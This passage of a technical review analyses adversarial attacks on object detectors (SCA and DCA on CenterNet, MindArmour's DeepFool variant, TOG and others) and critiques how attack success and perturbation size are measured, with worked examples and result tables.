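DCA has three variants. DCA-G can change the whole image. DCA-L changes only squares around the target positions, with a default size of 60 pixels. In example images, small squares miss the faces of a person and a dog, while large ones cover a lot of background. DCA-S builds a more precise mask from the gradients of the category scores with respect to four layers of the network. It scales each layer's gradients to between 0 and 1, enlarges them to the size of the image, and allows changes only where all four exceed 0.5.

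### Results on CenterNet

The tests used CenterNet with two backbones, ResNet-18 and the larger DLA-34. DAG served as the baseline, but on Faster R-CNN. These are the results on PASCAL VOC, with mAP in per cent and the average time per image:

| Attack | Backbone | Original | Attacked | Pixels changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCA | ResNet-18 | 71 | 6 | 0.2% | 32.5 |
| SCA | DLA-34 | 79 | 11 | 0.3% | 117.3 |
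| DCA-G | ResNet-18 | 71 | 7 | 99% | 0.7 |
| DCA-G | DLA-34 | 79 | 5 | 99% | 1.2 |
| DCA-L | ResNet-18 | 71 | 8 | 32% | 1.6 |
| DCA-L | DLA-34 | 79 | 8 | 32% | 3.1 |
| DCA-S | ResNet-18 | 71 | 7 | 26% | 2.2 |
| DCA-S | DLA-34 | 79 | 6 | 28% | 4.0 |
| DAG | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 70 | 5 | 99% | 9.8 |

On ResNet-18, SCA and DCA-G do about the same damage. SCA changes roughly 500 of the image's 262,144 pixels, while DCA-G changes almost all of them, but SCA takes 46 times as long. On DLA-34, SCA takes 98 times as long as DCA-G, and the detector's mAP after the attack is twice as high. Xie, Hu and colleagues attribute the long running time to both Category-Wise DeepFool and the linear solver, but they don't time them separately.

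DCA-G probably stops long before its thirtieth step in most runs. Its root-mean-square change on ResNet-18 is 0.0052 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.3 levels, equivalent to about three steps in the same direction. Like DAG, it stops when its target sets are empty, so it does not use the rest of its budget to lower mAP further.

The COCO results are:

| Attack | Backbone | Original | Attacked | Pixels changed | Seconds |
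|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCA | ResNet-18 | 28 | 2.7 | 0.4% | 50.4 |
| SCA | DLA-34 | 37 | 3.0 | 0.7% | 216.0 |
| DCA-G | ResNet-18 | 28 | 0.2 | 99% | 2.4 |
| DCA-G | DLA-34 | 37 | 0.2 | 99% | 4.9 |
| DCA-L | ResNet-18 | 28 | 0.6 | 38% | 3.4 |
| DCA-L | DLA-34 | 37 | 0.8 | 39% | 6.3 |
| DCA-S | ResNet-18 | 28 | 0.3 | 30% | 4.7 |
| DCA-S | DLA-34 | 37 | 0.4 | 31% | 8.5 |
| DAG | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 35 | 4.0 | 99% | 20.4 |

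Here SCA leaves more than ten times as much mAP as DCA-G. DCA-S comes close to DCA-G with less than a third of the pixels. It also beats DCA-L, or matches it after rounding, on both datasets and both backbones while changing fewer pixels.

Liao and colleagues attribute the stronger results on COCO to the detector's lower confidence there. Part of the difference may come from the metric, since the original COCO scores look like ten-threshold averages, which are stricter about box position. Accuracy fell more for small objects than for large ones, and they suggest this is because the attack has to overcome more heatmap pixels on a large object.

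Some of the attacked scores in the 2023 paper were probably carried over from the 2020 version. On VOC, SCA and DCA-G each leave the same mAP in both versions for both backbones, although the scores before the attack differ (67% and 77% in 2020, 71% and 79% in 2023). Liao and colleagues trained their own detectors, whereas Xie, Hu and colleagues used published ones, so four identical results would be a surprising coincidence.

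### How sparse SCA is

SCA's main claimed advantage is the small share of pixels it changes, but that share is less certain than the tables suggest. The 2020 version reports averages of 0.22% to 0.65% for SCA, while the shares for its 18 example images range from 2.00% to 11.72%. Even the lowest of these is about three times the highest average.

The 2020 version also limits how far SCA may change any pixel value. In tests on 100 COCO images, a tighter limit made the attack change more pixels and run longer, and limits below about 13 levels also made it less effective. The gap might exist because the example images come from runs with a tighter limit than the averages, but the captions don't give the limit.

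The size of SCA's changes is also puzzling. On VOC with ResNet-18, the root-mean-square change over the whole image is 0.00041. If only 0.2% of the pixels changed, each moved by about 2 levels out of 255. The linear solver moves a value as far as necessary before going on to the next, so it should make larger changes to individual pixels. It would also be surprising if 500 changes of this size removed nine tenths of a detector's mAP.

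Tests with JPEG files make these averages harder to accept. Liao and colleagues saved the attacked VOC images as JPEGs, a format that discards fine detail, and loaded them again. The ResNet-18 detector's mAP under SCA was then 31%, up from 6% without compression, while under DCA it was 10%, up from 7%. Compression might well weaken a sparse attack more, but the JPEG images that SCA made using DLA-34 still lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the attack, from 71% to 44%. Changes of two levels in 0.3% of the pixels would be unlikely to do that much damage after compression. The larger shares of changed pixels in the example images fit this result better.

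### What the experiments say about DeepFool

SCA uses x^B, the output of Category-Wise DeepFool, only to place a flat surface. It then returns to x and builds a different perturbation, so comparing SCA with DCA does not compare DeepFool with PGD. Xie, Hu and colleagues report neither the mAP nor the size of the change at x^B. Their results therefore give no direct evidence that the DeepFool step finds small changes, which was its purpose in the original algorithm.

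The sparse solver may also hide the effect of the missing term. It only requires the first stage to produce an image in which the target heatmap pixels have changed class. A poor choice of rival or a very short step adds iterations, but the loop continues until the set is empty. Short steps could help, because they stop closer to the true boundary. One could test this by running Category-Wise DeepFool with each numerator, without the solver, and measuring the L2 length and the mAP. Running DCA at the same L2 length would then show how DeepFool compares with PGD on this detector.

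The DAG rows in the tables don't provide a baseline for CenterNet either, since a score of 5% on Faster R-CNN is weak evidence of how hard CenterNet is to attack. DAG attacks all active proposals together, although Liao and colleagues criticise it for attacking one per iteration. They also argue that methods for anchor-based detectors cannot attack anchor-free ones directly, but DAG's segmentation version already works on pixels with class scores, so running its loss on CenterNet's heatmap pixels would have been a natural comparison.

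Human pose estimation, where CenterNet locates 17 points on the body, is the only task where SCA and DCA-G can be compared with existing attacks on the same network. On COCO's keypoint images, with DLA-34 as the backbone, the original mAP was 53%. Existing attacks based on FGSM and PGD reduced it to 31% and 11%, while SCA reduced it to 3% and DCA-G to 0%. DCA-G's perturbation was three times as large in L2 as the PGD attack's, which may explain its better result. SCA's perturbation was slightly smaller than the PGD attack's, so its advantage is more convincing, but it took 130 seconds per image, compared with about 4 for the PGD attack.

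## DeepFool for detectors in the MindArmour library

Category-Wise DeepFool replaces a classifier's single label with one object category and the heatmap pixels that belong to it. MindArmour is an open-source library of attacks and defences for Huawei's deep-learning framework MindSpore. Its simpler method gives the whole image one label, the most common class among its objects, and then runs DeepFool much as it would on a classifier. According to the release notes for MindArmour 1.1.0, iterative gradient methods and DeepFool "now can be applied to Object Detection models". The notes list the feature as stable. There seems to be no paper on the method, so the source code is the only full description of it.

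The gradient methods needed little adapting because they follow the gradient of a loss that the user supplies. The developers mainly had to let them accept several inputs and labels at once. DeepFool compares class scores directly, and for a detector it needed new definitions of the label, the distance and the stopping condition.

### One iteration

The user supplies the image, the true boxes and classes, and a detector that returns a fixed number of boxes, each with a confidence and a list of class logits. Let c be the most frequent true class, N the number of boxes and zᵢ(k) the logit of class k on box i. In MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.deep_fool*, each iteration runs as follows:

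1. For every class k other than c, compute the average absolute gap F(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ |zᵢ(k) − zᵢ(c)|.
2. Compute the gradient difference W(k) = Σᵢ [ ∇zᵢ(k) − ∇zᵢ(c) ].
3. Choose the class with the smallest F(k) / ‖W(k)‖.
4. Add ( F(k) / ‖W(k)‖² ) · W(k) for that class to the total change, multiply the total by 1.02 and add it to the original image.
5. Run the detector again and stop if few enough correct detections remain.

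The default limit is 50 iterations, and there is no perturbation budget. If two classes are equally common, c is the one with the lower class number.

As in Category-Wise DeepFool, each iteration needs one backward pass per class, which for COCO adds up to 4,000 over a full run.

### When the attack stops

The code counts a true object as detected if at least one predicted box has the correct top class and an IoU above 0.5 with the object. It counts detected objects in the original image and again after every iteration. The attack succeeds when the new count is at most the original count times `reserve_ratio` (0.3 by default), rounded down.

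Rounding makes the rule stricter for images with few objects. If the detector originally found three objects, the limit of 0.9 on how many may stay rounds down to 0, so the attack must remove all three. It must also remove three if the detector found four, and seven if it found nine or ten. If the detector found nothing correctly in the original image, the attack already meets the rule and returns the image unchanged.

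The count doesn't use a confidence threshold. The code adds each matching box's confidence to its IoU to form a score, but the stopping check discards that score. A box with a confidence of 0.01 therefore counts as a detection if its top class is right, although most users would never see it. On YOLO, where objectness is separate from the class scores, the attack could suppress a car's objectness almost completely and the car would still count as detected. Users can avoid this only by filtering the boxes before they reach the attack.

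The rule does not count false detections, however many an attack adds. It mostly measures mislabelling. A box that moves until its IoU is 0.5 or less also counts as a loss, but the step is not designed to move boxes that far.

### Three cars and a person

Suppose that an image contains three cars and one person, and that the detector returns exactly one box for each. The most frequent class is "car". The logits might be:

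| Box | Car | Bus | Person | Gap, car and bus | Gap, car and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on a car | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2, on a car | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3, on a car | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 4, on the person | 0.5 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Average | | | | 1.625 | 4.875 |

If the two gradient differences have the same length, the attack moves towards "bus". It raises the "bus" score and lowers the "car" score on all four boxes, including the person's, where neither class matters. The average still includes the gap of 0.5 on that box, which makes "bus" look closer than it is for the cars.

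The person's label changes only if "bus" overtakes "person" there, which would take a gain of 6 points. The attack counts as a success even if one of the four original detections remains, so it can succeed by turning all three cars into buses and leaving the person untouched. If "person" had been the nearest class, the step would have strengthened the detection of the person.

Mixed scenes cause more trouble. In an image with four cars, three people and three stop signs, removing every car leaves six detections, but the rule allows only three. At least three of the others must disappear as a side effect, because the label stays "car" for the whole run, even after no cars are left. DAG avoids this by assigning a correct class to every proposal.

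### Absolute gaps

On a classifier, DeepFool can safely use the absolute difference between two scores because it stops as soon as the sign changes. On a detector, some boxes cross the boundary before others. Suppose that "car" leads "bus" by 2 on one box and trails it by 2 on another. The second box has already changed class, but the average absolute gap is 2, the same as if "car" led by 2 on both, so the step is just as long.

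The step can also get longer. If both boxes respond equally to the change, successive iterations take the leads from +2 and −2 to +1 and −3, then to 0 and −4, then to −1 and −5 (ignoring the factor of 1.02). The average absolute gap stays at 2 for three iterations and then rises to 3. From then on, every step that widens the gap also lengthens the next step, unless another class becomes the nearest. The stopping rule would usually end the run first. But in a mixed scene where the people are still detected, the attack may keep adding larger and larger changes for cars that are already misclassified.

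DAG and Category-Wise DeepFool both drop outputs from their target sets once those outputs have changed class. MindArmour uses all N boxes in every iteration, regardless of their current class or position in the image.

### A sum divided by an average

MindArmour averages the gaps in the first step over boxes but sums the gradients in the second. The function that computes the gradients, in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.utils.util*, gives every box a weight of 1. This mismatch divides every estimated distance by the same number, so it shortens the perturbation step but doesn't change which class is nearest.

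The average lead of c over the chosen class has the gradient −W/N. In the linear approximation, moving the image by (F / ‖W‖²) · W therefore changes that average by exactly −F/N, whether or not the boxes' gradients agree. If c leads on every box, F is the average lead, so the attack covers only 1/N of the way to the point where the average lead is zero.

With the four boxes above, the first step lowers the average lead by about 0.41 instead of 1.66, including the overshoot. If every box responds equally, getting all three cars classified as buses takes 12 iterations. Summing both quantities, or averaging both, would reduce this to 3. With 300 boxes that all start with the same lead, 50 iterations reduce that lead by about 16%. With SSD's 8,732 default boxes, they reduce it by about 0.6%, so the attack would almost certainly run out of iterations.

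Another line of the code has the opposite effect. If the user states the range of pixel values, the attack multiplies the total change by the width of that range. This changes nothing for images between 0 and 1, but for images between 0 and 255 it makes every step 255 times as long, although the gradients already refer to the 0 to 255 scale. On a detector with 300 boxes, the two errors nearly cancel, and a step covers about 87% of the average lead. With four boxes, a step would go 65 times as far as needed, at least until the pixel values hit their limits. The classifier version contains the same line, without the averaging that might offset it.

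### Padded labels

Images contain different numbers of objects, so programs that process them in batches usually pad each image's list of labels to a fixed length with dummy entries. MindArmour doesn't mask these entries when it chooses an image's label, so it counts them like real objects.

Padding the label list is hard to avoid because its length must equal the number of boxes that the detector predicts. The gradient function expects that number, but DeepFool passes it the length of the label list. If a detector returns 300 boxes for a street photograph with a person, a car and a stop sign, the list needs 300 labels, of which 297 are padding.

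If the padding value is 0, the image's label becomes class 0, which in many detectors means background. The attack then finds the class closest to background and raises its score. If that class is "car", the step makes the car easier to detect. If the padding value is −1, another common choice, the function that counts the labels raises an error, which stops the attack. Padding does not affect the stopping rule, because a dummy box of zero size has an IoU of 0 with every prediction.

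A user could instead fill the spare places with copies of the real objects. If every object gets the same number of copies, the most frequent class and the stopping rule do not change.

Two documented options should fail outright. The L∞ version uses a norm that the numerical library NumPy computes only for arrays of one or two dimensions, but a colour image has three. One-hot labels, each a list of zeros with a single 1, reach the stopping check before the code converts them to class numbers, so the comparison there fails.

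### Testing and published results

The commit that added the feature to MindArmour tests it on a stand-in network instead of a detector. The network applies a softmax to random arrays. Each image has ten boxes and ten labels, so the problem of unequal lengths does not arise. The "image" determines only the class scores, and the boxes come from a second random array that the attack never changes. The test discards the result without checking it.

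The attack probably doesn't reach its first iteration. Random boxes very rarely overlap by more than half, so the chance that the stand-in network detects anything correctly at the start is well below 1% per run. When the network detects nothing correctly, the attack returns the input immediately.

That would explain how an obvious error got into the same commit. For each image, the original code compared predictions with only as many true objects as there were images in the batch, so with a batch of one it checked a single object. The repository's history, *18 Commits (master)*, lists a fix for two DeepFool and gradient-method issues right after the commit, and the first released version in MindSpore's documentation counts all the objects. The averaging, scaling and treatment of padding are the same in that release and in version 2.0.

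This attack appears to have no published results on a real detector, whether for mAP, success rate or the size of the changes. There also seem to be none for any DeepFool computed directly on YOLO, SSD or Faster R-CNN, although such a test could be easy to miss in a paper on another subject. SCA has been tested on CenterNet, but the figures don't measure its DeepFool stage separately.

A fair test would need a corrected version first. The smallest repair is to restrict both sums to boxes that still have class c as their top class, and to use the signed lead:

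F(k) = Σᵢ [ zᵢ(c) − zᵢ(k) ], W(k) = Σᵢ [ ∇zᵢ(k) − ∇zᵢ(c) ]

This is Category-Wise DeepFool with the missing term restored, applied to boxes instead of heatmap pixels. To handle mixed scenes, the attack would also need to choose a new c once the first class had no detections left. Even then, one box with a large lead could dominate the sum.

Experiments that compute a perturbation on a classifier and then add it to a detector's input don't use the detector's gradients, so they measure how well the perturbation transfers rather than how well a white-box attack on the detector works. *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* takes this approach, though without DeepFool. It trains a generator against image classifiers such as VGG16, then resizes or tiles the resulting perturbations to fit the detector's images. Its conference version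 tested such perturbations on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. DeepFool is poorly suited to this kind of attack because it stops just past the classifier's boundary, and a detector's boundaries are unlikely to lie in the same place.

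## How attack success is measured

MindArmour's DeepFool stops once few enough correct detections remain, and DAG stops once no target proposal is still classified correctly. These stopping rules don't show how well the detector still works, so researchers measure that from the detector's final output. Different measures can rank the same attacks differently. Researchers also have to measure how much the image changed, because an attack is weaker if it needs a more visible perturbation to do the same damage.

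### mAP under attack

The most common measure is the detector's mAP on the attacked images. Detectors start from different scores, so many papers also give the loss as a share of the original score:

relative mAP loss = 1 − mAP(attacked) / mAP(original)

Xie, Hu and colleagues abbreviate this ratio to "ASR", which usually stands for attack success rate. Their sparse attack SCA lowered the mAP of CenterNet with a DLA-34 backbone from 79% to 11% on PASCAL VOC. The resulting "ASR" of 0.86 means that mAP fell by 86% of its original value, not that 86% of the attacks succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues call the same ratio "percentage drop in mAP", which is clearer.

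Attacked mAP and relative loss can rank the same results differently. On COCO, SCA reduced CenterNet's mAP to 2.7% with a ResNet-18 backbone and 3.0% with DLA-34, so ResNet-18 did worse by attacked mAP. But DLA-34 started from a higher mAP, and its relative loss was slightly larger (0.92 against 0.91).

### What one AP score hides

Suppose a test set consists of one image of four cars. The detector finds all four, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and makes no false detections. Its AP for cars is 1.0.

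An attack now removes the two least confident boxes. Precision is still 1 up to a recall of 0.5, but the detector never reaches a higher recall, so AP falls to 0.5. (Averaging over 101 recall levels gives 0.505, because the level at 0.50 counts too.)

A different attack leaves all four cars in place and adds four false boxes with a confidence of 0.95. The false boxes now rank first, and precision develops as follows:

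| Cars found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

The smoothing step in AP, which *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) also describes, copies the highest precision back to the lower recall levels. Every precision value becomes 0.5, so AP is 0.5 again, although the detector missed no objects.

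If the attack instead adds a hundred false boxes with a confidence of 0.3, they all rank below the four cars. Precision is 1 at every recall level, so AP stays at 1.0. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector would output 104 boxes, 100 of them wrong.

*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) also notes that AP ignores false boxes that rank below the last correct one. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives an example with ten objects and ten predictions, one of them false. AP is 0.81 if the false prediction ranks first and 0.90 if it ranks last, where it does not lower AP. When there is only one object, AP is even more sensitive to false boxes that outrank the correct one, since n of them reduce it to 1 / (n + 1). *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) tested this kind of case by adding more and more tiny, fully confident boxes around one correct detection, and mAP fell as expected.

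AP also depends only on the order of the confidences, not their values. If an attack divides all four confidences by ten, to between 0.06 and 0.09, AP remains 1.0 as long as the evaluation keeps boxes with such low confidence, even though the detector would no longer report the cars at any ordinary threshold.

On a real test set these effects are less extreme, because AP ranks the boxes from all images together. A false box scored 0.3 in one image outranks a correct box scored 0.2 in another and lowers the precision at that correct box's rank. Adding the hundred false boxes leaves AP almost unchanged only if nearly all correct boxes in the test set score above 0.3. Very different outputs can still have the same AP. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) shows three sets of detections for one COCO image with the same AP but very different precision-recall curves, and proposes an error measure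 with separate components for different kinds of mistake.

mAP can also exaggerate an attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes two ways in which this happens. A patch may break one car's box into several smaller ones, none of which overlaps the car enough to match it, so the evaluator counts one missed car and several false detections. Or the box may end up just below the IoU threshold, which counts as both a miss and a false detection. The paper argues that the detector still works in these cases and that the attack does not endanger safety. This is reasonable if a vehicle only needs to know that something is ahead. It is less convincing if the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box.

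### Success rates for each goal

Chow and colleagues define a separate success rate for each of TOG's three goals. All three compare the output on the attacked image with the output on the original image, and t is an IoU threshold:

- Vanishing: the share of original detections that no box on the attacked image overlaps with an IoU of at least t.
- Fabrication: the share of images with more detections after the attack than before.
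- Mislabelling: the share of original detections that a box of the chosen wrong class overlaps with an IoU of at least t.

The fabrication rate is the share of images in which the attack increases the number of detections, while the other two rates are calculated over objects. An image counts as one success whether the attack adds one extra box or a thousand. If an attack removes three real objects and adds three false ones, the number of detections is unchanged, so the image counts as a failure.

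The vanishing rate doesn't depend on the predicted class. A car that the detector labels "bus" has not vanished, because a box still covers it. For mislabelling, Chow and colleagues add a misdetection rate, which counts any wrong class as long as the box stays in place. The difference between this rate and the mislabelling rate is the share of objects that changed to a class the attacker did not choose.

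Other measures work on whole images. The fooling ratio is the number of successfully attacked images divided by the number of images, and it means nothing until the author defines success. Nguyen and colleagues cite a patch attack, DPAttack, for which an image counts only if the detector outputs no boxes at all. They also describe two measures called blind degree:

image-level blind degree = images with at least one detection / all images

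instance-level blind degree = detections / images

Both metrics count only detections above a stated confidence. Despite the name, a higher value means that the detector is less blind. If every original image had at least one detection, the image-level value is 1 minus DPAttack's fooling ratio at the same threshold. The image-level value stays at 1 if an attack removes nine of ten objects from every image, whereas the instance-level value would show most of that damage.

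Two further measures separate missed objects from false alarms:

false-negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

false positives per image = FP / number of images

The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall. The table applies these measures to the image of four cars, using a confidence threshold of 0.25 for everything except AP. The false boxes do not touch the cars, and the attacker's chosen wrong class is "bus":

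| Effect of the attack | AP for cars | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling | False-negative rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars lost | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Four false boxes at 0.95 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| A hundred false boxes at 0.3 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| All four cars labelled "bus" | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| All confidences divided by ten | 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

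No single column distinguishes all five effects, but the false-negative rate and the number of false positives per image together come close. Ranking attacks by these two measures can also reverse their order by mAP. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) reports both beside mAP for patches on radar images of ships. At an IoU of 0.5, mAP was lower under DPatch than under RobustDPatch (90.4% against 92.2%), but the detector missed fewer ships under DPatch (6.5% against 8.7%) and produced fewer false boxes per image (0.052 against 0.143).

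### Why a false-positive rate doesn't work

In classification, the false-positive rate is a standard measure:

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Calculating the false positive rate requires the number of true negatives, the cases where the system correctly found nothing. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) notes that an image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not report. Because these true negatives are counted in the denominator, the rate is zero however many false boxes the detector reports.

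Nguyen and colleagues include the false positive rate in their survey, but they define a true negative as an object that is neither in the ground truth nor detected, and such objects can't be counted. Counting the detector's candidate boxes instead would give a finite number, but it would depend on the detector's design. For example, if 4 candidates were correct and 100 were false, the rate would be about 1% on SSD, which has 8,732 default boxes, and 34% on a Faster R-CNN with 300 proposals. The number of false positives per image avoids this problem because it doesn't require counting true negatives.

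### Measuring the change to the image

Papers often rescale L0 and L2 before reporting them. Chow and colleagues divide L2 by the number of pixels, which makes the same noise look weaker on larger images, because L2 grows only with the square root of that number. Their figures for untargeted TOG on PASCAL VOC show the effect. The last column converts them to a root-mean-square change per colour value, on the scale from 0 to 255:

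| Detector | Input size | Reported L2 (× 1,000) | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 | 300 × 300 | 0.120 | 5.3 levels |
| YOLOv3-D | 416 × 416 | 0.083 | 5.1 levels |
| SSD512 | 512 × 512 | 0.070 | 5.3 levels |
| Faster R-CNN | 600 × 600 | 0.058 | 5.1 levels |

The noise is practically equally strong in the attacks on SSD300 and Faster R-CNN, although the attack on SSD300 seems to need twice as much distortion. Xie, Hu and colleagues define L2 distortion as the plain length of the change, yet report values of around 0.005 for DCA-G. On a 512 × 512 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a length of 0.005 would be an average change of about 0.0015 brightness levels, which is far too small to matter. They probably divided the length by the square root of the number of values in the image.

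PSNR, which RAP uses to limit its distortion, has several versions. Nguyen and colleagues' formula uses the brightest value in the image instead of the fixed 255, so the same noise gives a lower PSNR on a dark photograph. It also divides the squared change by the number of pixels instead of the number of colour values. Taken literally, this triples the mean squared change on a colour image and lowers the PSNR by 4.8 decibels.

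The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. If the original and attacked images have means μ and μ′, standard deviations s and s′, and covariance c, the usual form is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + k₁)(2c + k₂) / [ (μ² + μ′² + k₁)(s² + s′² + k₂) ]

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Chow and colleagues consider SSIM closer to human perception than the norms. It also allows a comparison between attacks that each optimise a different norm.

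SSIM depends heavily on the area over which it is computed. Noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels gives an SSIM of about 0.99 on an image with a standard deviation of 60. In a small window of clear sky with a standard deviation of 5, the same noise gives about 0.63 with the usual constant. Chow and colleagues' formula uses statistics for a whole colour channel, but TOG's values of 0.86 to 0.88 are too low for a whole-channel calculation unless the images had very little contrast. Their software probably averaged over small windows. SSIM values from different papers may therefore be on different scales.

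### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

Some papers define an attack as finding the smallest perturbation that succeeds, as DeepFool does, but then use a fixed perturbation budget, as PGD does. Chow and colleagues define an attack as finding the smallest change that produces the wrong detections, but their attack, TOG, uses projection to keep the change within a fixed budget. Xie, Hu and colleagues also first pose the problem as minimising a norm, then run their PGD-based attack, DCA, with a fixed ε.

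A paper on PGD-type attacks should report how much the attack degrades detection at a stated ε. A paper on DeepFool-type attacks should report the perturbation distance for each image, the rule for success and the share of images on which the attack failed. An average distance alone is not enough, because a few images that need large perturbations can dominate it and leaving out failures makes it look smaller.

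A curve of damage against budget puts both on the same axes. Let dᵢ be the smallest successful change that a DeepFool-type attack found for image i. Its success rate at budget ε is

S(ε) = number of images with dᵢ ≤ ε / number of images

For PGD, the researcher runs the attack again at each budget. Suppose that a DeepFool-type attack needed L2 changes of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5 and 3.0 on five images, and that PGD under the same norm and success rule gave the results in the third column:

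| L2 budget | DeepFool-type attack | PGD | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a budget of 1, PGD missed an image that the DeepFool-type attack could break. At a budget of 2, PGD broke all five images, so the DeepFool-type attack's distance of 3.0 for the last image was an overestimate. Both curves are lower bounds, and taking the better result for each image gives a tighter bound.

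mAP needs one more step because it has no value for a single image's success. At each budget, the researcher can use the attacked version of every image with dᵢ ≤ ε and the original version of all others, and compute mAP on the mixed set. The comparison still favours PGD somewhat, because PGD keeps doing damage after the point where DeepFool would stop.

An ideal attack's success curve never falls as the budget grows, because every image allowed at ε = 4 is also allowed at ε = 8. If a measured curve falls, the attack missed effective changes that the larger budget allowed.

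### Detections that remain but are wrong

In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four detectors built from spiking neural networks, which send all-or-nothing pulses between units and suit low-power chips. They also attacked the ordinary detectors from which these were derived. For three of the four spiking detectors, PGD made most detections disappear. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept producing boxes, but nearly all of them were wrong. In one example, all five detections moved to places with no object. Kang and Baek call this failure Quality Corruption (QC).

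To measure it, they compare the loss of accuracy with the loss of detections:

QCI = relative mAP loss − relative fall in the number of detections

Both terms are percentages. A value near zero means that accuracy and the number of detections fall by similar percentages, and a large positive value means that the boxes remain but are wrong. The number of detections does not reflect whether the detections are the same, so replacing four correct boxes with four false ones leaves it unchanged.

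These are the results for ten steps of PGD with an L∞ budget, on the first 1,000 images of COCO's 2017 validation set. YOLOv3-tiny is the ordinary detector on which EMS-YOLO is based:

| Detector | Budget | Fall in detections | Relative mAP loss | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% | +63.0 |
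| YOLOv3-tiny | 8/255 | 99.6% | 95.9% | −3.7 |

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, EMS-YOLO's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 52.8% to 4.2%, while the number of detections fell by less than a third. A safety monitor that only counts detections could easily miss the loss of accuracy.

But the attack uses PGD to lower the sum of the detection confidences, so in this report's terms it is a vanishing attack, not one designed to produce wrong boxes. It got worse as the budget grew, removing 72.2% of detections at 4/255 but only 29.0% at 8/255. A well-optimized vanishing attack would remove at least as many detections at 8/255 as at 4/255, so ten steps were not enough.

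Kang and Baek's checks support this reading. With 100 steps, QCI dropped from +63.0 to +5.6. With 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, 89.0% of detections were removed and QCI was +0.4. Kang and Baek argue that QC persists at 100 steps and so is not caused by poor optimisation. Yet +5.6 is almost the same as the +5.5 of SpikeYOLO, another spiking detector, which they classify as an ordinary case of vanishing.

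APGD also reduced mAP slightly less than ten-step PGD, with a relative loss of 89.4% rather than 92.0%. This can happen because APGD is more effective at lowering confidences, which mAP does not measure.

One possible explanation is masked gradients, where a network's gradients are a poor guide to which changes would work. Spiking networks are an obvious candidate because a pulse either occurs or doesn't, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere and training uses a smooth substitute. Kang and Baek reject this explanation for three reasons. Perturbations from other models barely affected EMS-YOLO, whereas transferred attacks often beat white-box ones when gradients are masked. Attacks with more steps removed more detections. Adding a term that disturbs the internal state of the spiking units raised the relative mAP loss on EMS-YOLO by 2.4 points but had no measurable effect on the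 other three models.

The first two reasons show that the gradients contain useful information, but not that ten steps are enough to exploit it. The third is weak because the 2.4-point gain is smaller than the variation in mAP on unaltered images, which differed by up to 3 points between runs.

Kang and Baek also present QC as the first case in which a standard untargeted attack ruined accuracy without removing most detections. But Chow and colleagues' untargeted attack had already filled three of four example images with false objects on Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector. Their attack increased the full training loss, which does not specifically favor removing detections. The ordinary detectors in Kang and Baek's tests may have lost their boxes mainly because the attack used a loss that favored removing them.

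### A common test of open-source attacks

Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove some of the differences between papers by running five published attacks under the same conditions. The 2025 version of their survey tests the attacks on all 5,000 images of COCO's 2017 validation set, against Faster R-CNN with a ResNet50 backbone and YOLOv3 with a Darknet53 backbone. Each attack had an L∞ budget of 10/255 and could use the detector's output once or ten times, which for a white-box attack means one or ten iterations.

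TOG is the only one of the five that is mainly a white-box attack on the whole image. DPatch and DPAttack change small areas and have no L∞ limit. CAT and EBAD are transfer attacks, but here the models used to compute the perturbation include the detector under attack. "EBAD, single" uses that detector alone, and the "ensemble" versions use both. The table gives the remaining mAP in per cent:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, 1 query | Faster R-CNN, 10 queries | YOLOv3, 1 query | YOLOv3, 10 queries |
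|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 58.1 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| TOG, untargeted | 48.3 | 25.8 | 45.0 | 21.7 |
| TOG, vanishing | 44.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| TOG, fabrication | 51.4 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 38.3 |
| EBAD, single | 44.0 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| EBAD, ensemble | 44.4 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| CAT, ensemble | 54.4 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| DPAttack | 46.8 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| DPatch | 55.3 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 50.7 |

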